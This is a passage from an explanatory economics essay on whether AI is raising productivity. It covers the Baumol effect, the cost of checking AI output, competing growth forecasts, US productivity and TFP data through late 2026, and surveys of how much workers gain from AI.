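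Economists call the mechanism the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it with William Bowen. Their example was a string quartet, which still needs four players and as much time as ever to perform a given piece. Musicians' pay has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying services that become more expensive, those services take a growing share of spending. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that another doubling of farming productivity would barely affect GDP, because farming is now a very small part of the economy.

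An imaginary economy shows how large the effect can be. Productivity grows by 5% a year in a sector that produces 30% of output and by 0.5% in the rest. Growth for the whole economy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

(0.30 × 5%) + (0.70 × 0.5%) = 1.85%

Now suppose that the fast sector's products become so cheap that its share of output falls to 15%:

(0.15 × 5%) + (0.85 × 0.5%) = 1.175%, or about 1.2%

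Overall growth has fallen by more than a third, although neither sector has slowed. If AI then doubled productivity growth in the fast sector to 10%, overall growth would recover only to about 1.9%. Raising growth in the slow sector from 0.5% to 1.5% instead would bring the total to about 2%.

The optimists' best reply is that AI, unlike most earlier machines, can do service work. Baily and colleagues give the example of agents that make medical appointments, follow up on treatment and submit insurance claims. If AI frees nurses and doctors from paperwork, they can treat more patients in the same hours. Much of the work in these sectors is physical or personal, and Kishtainy notes that AI would have to learn to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before it could take over completely. But it doesn't have to do that to raise productivity. In the example above, one extra percentage point of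 growth in the slow sector was enough.

Some of the benefit may also not show up in the statistics. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo want AI to help teachers and doctors tailor lessons and treatments to each person, which might require more teachers and doctors. That would improve education and health but might not raise measured output per hour.

### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) that computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and that people could generally rely on the results. A spreadsheet calculated correctly even if someone had typed in a wrong number. Generative AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or a piece of code, and can make mistakes that look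 convincing. Someone accountable for the work therefore has to check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

Suppose a report takes ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and an expert checks it in three, the job takes four hours, and productivity is two and a half times as high. If checking takes nine hours or more, the firm gains nothing. Even if drafting takes no time, the job still takes as long as the checking. As drafting gets faster, further speedups save less time, and once it takes no time, only faster checking can raise productivity.

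Frey cites two studies to show that the productivity gain from AI depends on the kind of work. In customer support, where the tasks were standardised and the answers fairly easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. But they used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to their effect in late 2026.

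The broader point still holds, because somebody has to take responsibility for the result. How much this limits growth depends on whether checking gets easier. Software is a hopeful case, since agents can now run tests and fix the errors they find. Frey accepts that AI can speed up work where outputs are easy to test and errors do little harm. In law and medicine, where this is often not the case, he thinks firms will need audit trails, clear standards of care and new rules, and that these will come more slowly than new AI models.

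However, senior lawyers have always had to check junior lawyers' drafts. If checking an AI's draft takes no longer, the firm saves all the time the junior would have spent writing. Frey worries that if firms stop training juniors, they may later run short of people who can do the checking.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

A technology can raise output per hour a lot without making it grow faster for long. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to explain this. Light bulbs made workplaces safer and easier to see in, but once every workplace had them, they had no further direct effect. If a new tool raises output per hour by 10% and takes ten years to spread, growth is about 1 percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its old rate.

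The dynamo, which generates electric power, had a longer effect because it was a general-purpose technology that led to other inventions, such as the redesigned factory. The microscope made research more productive, so it could raise growth for as long as researchers kept making discoveries with it. The economists conclude that generative AI resembles both. If they are right that it resembles the microscope, AI could speed up growth even if it did little for services directly, because researchers would keep finding better methods and products for other industries.

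The evidence from Baily and colleagues is mostly about activity rather than results. Scientists use Anthropic's Claude far more than their share of employment would suggest, and since 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research. The number of AI-related patents in the United States has been about 50% higher since 2019, but that rise came before ChatGPT, and such patents mainly reflect research on AI rather than research done with it. They call the evidence "suggestive" and add that generative AI must contribute as much as earlier machine learning did just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace.

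Research has bottlenecks too. The physicist Richard Jones argues in Soft Machines' *Productivity and artificial intelligence* that AI will speed up research only where it speeds up the slowest step. In drug development, AI is good at proposing molecules, but the slowest step is finding out which ones work in patients, because laboratory tests and disease models predict this badly. BenevolentAI, a British company that uses AI to find drugs, laid off 180 people after one of its candidates failed in a clinical trial. Most drug candidates fail, so one failure proves little, but it suggests judging AI's effect on medical research by how many drugs pass their trials rather than how many enter them.

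## What do forecasts and the data to late 2026 show?

In 2023 Wolf cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. The best-known sceptical estimate is far lower. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 0.7% in total over ten years.

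If output per hour grows by 1% a year, the lower of the two forecasts, it will be 10.5% higher after ten years. If it grows by 2.5% a year, the higher forecast, it will be 28% higher, which is about 16% above the level under the lower forecast (1.28 / 1.105 ≈ 1.16).

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, because TFP leaves out the gains from extra equipment that firms buy to use AI. The Financial Times' 2024 column *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth* puts Acemoglu's estimate at no more than 0.2 percentage points a year. That adds up to about 2% over a decade, still only an eighth of Goldman's figure.

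### Why the forecasts differ

Acemoglu's method is simple enough to check by hand. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one task raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that task's share of output. If a task that makes up 2% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more. For AI the sum is:

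gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu gave his inputs as 4.6% of tasks and an average saving of about 14%. The unrounded figures multiply to 0.66% over ten years, or roughly 0.06% a year.

Acemoglu derived both inputs from earlier estimates. About 20% of work in the American economy was exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which gives 4.6%. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. For the saving, he averaged the results of early trials, which gave a cut in labour costs of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%.

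The result is very sensitive to these choices. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same formula would give 6% over the decade.

Goldman assumed that AI would affect much more work, but according to the Financial Times column, timing is the bigger difference. The bank's precedents were the electric motor and the personal computer, which each raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points, starting about 20 years after the breakthrough. Its forecast was therefore for a decade of fast growth that wouldn't necessarily start in 2023. In a later note, Goldman expected most of the boost to world GDP to come after 2030, so weak figures in 2026 wouldn't refute its forecast.

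The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Acemoglu's method ignores the new tasks and products AI might create. Acemoglu replied that the AI industry was concentrating on other things, such as digital advertising. The method also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research, which could matter more than cheaper office work. A 2020 study found that American research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, so AI has a large decline to reverse.

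Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger's 2023 article *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Wolf cited, describes two possible futures without giving probabilities for either. In the low-productivity future, few firms other than the largest use AI well, and it mostly replaces workers in tasks where it is only slightly better than they are. In the high-productivity future, AI helps most workers with part of their jobs and also speeds up invention, so the growth rate keeps rising.

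The low-productivity future resembles what Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, call "so-so automation". Their example is the self-checkout till, which moves scanning from the cashier to the customer but makes the shop little more productive. They think AI could raise productivity more if firms designed it to give workers new tasks. They also think tax rules now favour machines over people.

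The estimates of 2023 and 2024 are now of historical interest, because they rest on models much weaker than those of late 2026. More recent ones still disagree:

| Estimate | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year on labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
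| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 percentage points a year on American labour productivity growth, over ten years |

Anthropic's estimate uses the same theorem as Acemoglu's, so most of the disagreement is about the inputs, which economists can measure, and not about theory. Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without help. The answers implied that Claude cut the time by about 80%. That figure leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends, and a company that sells AI has an interest in a high number.

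### American productivity since 2023

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is a respectable rate but not a boom. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a fuller account of the bureau's November release, puts growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The 3.6% in its title is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, a measure too volatile to show a trend.

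*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, breaks down the recent growth using figures for the whole business sector. The bank adjusts TFP for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

| Growth, % a year | Output per hour | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–22 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
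| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point, but only about 0.2 points of that came from TFP. Most of the rest came from extra capital and higher utilisation, whose combined contribution to growth nearly doubled to 1.3 points a year. During the internet boom, TFP accounted for well over half of productivity growth.

If AI caused the entire rise in TFP growth, it would have added roughly 0.65% to the level of TFP in just over three years. That is as much as Acemoglu expected in ten years, but small compared with Goldman's forecast. Nobody has shown that AI caused the rise.

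The latest year looks worse. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts unadjusted TFP growth at 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but TFP adjusted for utilisation fell by 0.42%. A restaurant that serves more customers with the same cooks and ovens has higher output per hour, but it may have no better way of cooking. The adjustment tries to remove such effects. Economists at the Richmond Fed, in a brief excerpted by Targeted News Service, think the adjusted series shows underlying productivity more clearly.

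One bad year is still weak evidence that AI isn't raising productivity. The bank has to estimate utilisation because it can't be observed directly, and quarterly TFP is erratic. Growth accounting can also hide AI's contribution. When a firm buys servers and its staff get more done, statisticians credit much of the gain to capital. A data centre that is finished but not yet busy adds to capital before it adds to output, which lowers measured TFP for a while, as the J-curve would.

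The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) examines whether the United States has moved from a long period of slow productivity growth to one of fast growth. Its statistical model is designed to separate lasting shifts in average growth from quarterly noise. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP.

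They then reran the model with data that stopped in 1997, when the internet boom had begun but few people were sure of it. The probabilities were rising then too, and output per hour again produced the more optimistic result. This is the best argument for patience with the TFP figures, because it shows that today's pattern is compatible with the start of a boom. However, the economists do not show how often the same pattern appeared without a boom following.

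### Why it is hard to credit AI

Much of the recent growth in output per hour reflects weak growth in hours. In the third quarter of 2026 output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%. AI might explain the weak growth in hours if firms are using it to avoid hiring. But an economist at Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026) that the labour force is also growing slowly. When firms can't find staff, they tend to work their existing staff harder, which raises productivity for as long as the staff tolerate it. Another economist in the article thought fewer people were moving to jobs that suited them better, which was holding productivity back.

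Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. This investment boom is an effect of AI on the economy, but it comes from building AI rather than using it, and its contribution to growth would end if the spending stopped. It also adds less to American output than these rates suggest, because many of the chips come from abroad. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that surging imports of AI-related goods weighed on growth in the same quarter.

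Data revisions are large enough to change the conclusions. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters without changing its estimates of output. That raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, a change as big as the recent rise in TFP growth. In November the bureau also raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, and its third-quarter figure is still preliminary.

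The estimates of hours may also be wrong for a reason unrelated to technology. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the bureau but not in their unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The bureau uses those records to correct its monthly figures. If the correction removes people who are still working, hours look too low and productivity too high, though nobody knows by how much.

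Industry data give little support to the idea that AI explains the American acceleration. Li finds that AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic, though its increase was the largest of any industry. In 2025 TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to a bureau report summarised by Targeted News Service. Output in finance and education is hard to measure, so the data could miss real gains there.

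European data also provide little evidence that generative AI has raised productivity growth. According to the Conference Board, output per hour fell in both Britain and Germany in 2023 and 2024 while it grew in the United States, although firms in all three countries could buy the same chatbots. American firms may have adopted them faster, but the United States also had the investment boom and stronger demand, which are enough to explain much of the difference.

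### Could the gains be hidden?

Wolf mentioned in June 2026 that the Peterson Institute had estimated a large rise in American GDP that was missing from official figures. GDP excludes the benefits of free chatbots, just as it excludes those of Wikipedia. Statisticians may also underestimate how quickly AI improves, and so record too little output when a subscription provides more than it did a year earlier.

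However, firms buy much of the AI, and GDP counts only final products, to avoid counting the same output twice. Suppose a law firm's AI becomes twice as good for the same fee, but the firm handles the same number of cases with the same staff. The AI company has produced more, but the economy's final output has not changed. Counting the missing AI output would raise GDP only if consumers, governments or foreigners bought it, or if statisticians should have treated it as investment.

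Even then, as with the earlier inventions Wolf wrote about, true growth is faster than measured growth only if statisticians miss a larger share of output than before. For true growth to be 3% when measured growth is 2.1%, the output they miss would have to increase by nearly 1% of total output each year. AI is improving fast enough to make this possible for a few years, but an estimate of how much output is missed at one point in time doesn't show that the amount is rising that fast.

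### Gains at work

A finding that Wolf cited in the same month points the opposite way. John Burn-Murdoch, chief data reporter of the Financial Times, found that app use has not kept up with the number of new apps. The obvious reason is that people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. The finding is good evidence that counting what AI produces overstates its value. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because app stores do not include the software that companies write for themselves.

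Surveys of workers have the same problem. Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor discuss one in a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked 350 software engineers, researchers and managers about their own gains from AI. On average, they said AI made them about three times as fast but their work only about twice as valuable. Their answers implied a smaller gain, 60%, when METR asked what share of their current value they could still produce if AI became unavailable.

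People overestimate the gain from speed because they use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst might add an interactive dashboard to a report. AI appears to have saved the days it would have taken to build by hand, but without AI the analyst would not have built it. METR treats even the lower figures as upper limits. In its earlier trial, developers took about 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The new survey's respondents also code an unusual amount, and those who coded less reported smaller gains.

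Faros, a software development platform, used activity records from 22,000 developers instead of self-reports. Developers produced more code and started more projects, but their work spent much longer in review and testing. Incidents in live systems were three times as common as when developers made little use of AI. This fits Frey's argument about the effort of checking. The records cannot prove that AI caused all of the deterioration, because firms that adopt AI quickly may also be changing other things. But they show why a firm may gain much less from AI than its programmers do.

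Scientists report a similar bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

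Seven hours is perhaps a sixth of a normal working week, although METR's results are a reason to distrust the exact figure. The backlog is more informative, and it fits Jones's argument that AI speeds up research only where it speeds up the slowest step. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research. AI may speed up those stages too, particularly in mathematics and computing, where computers can do the checking.

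### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that output per hour in American private nonfarm businesses will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The $400 stake goes to charity.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, so the average for the decade will stay above 1.8% unless growth averages less than about 1% a year from now through 2029. A deep recession or a collapse of the investment boom could cause that, and data revisions could still narrow his lead.

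A win for Brynjolfsson over Gordon would be weaker evidence about AI than their contest suggests. Nearly three years of the decade had passed before ChatGPT's release, and most of the acceleration since then has come from capital and utilisation. The threshold is also low. American output per hour grew by 2.1% a year between 1991 and 2005, and that did not refute Gordon's thesis.
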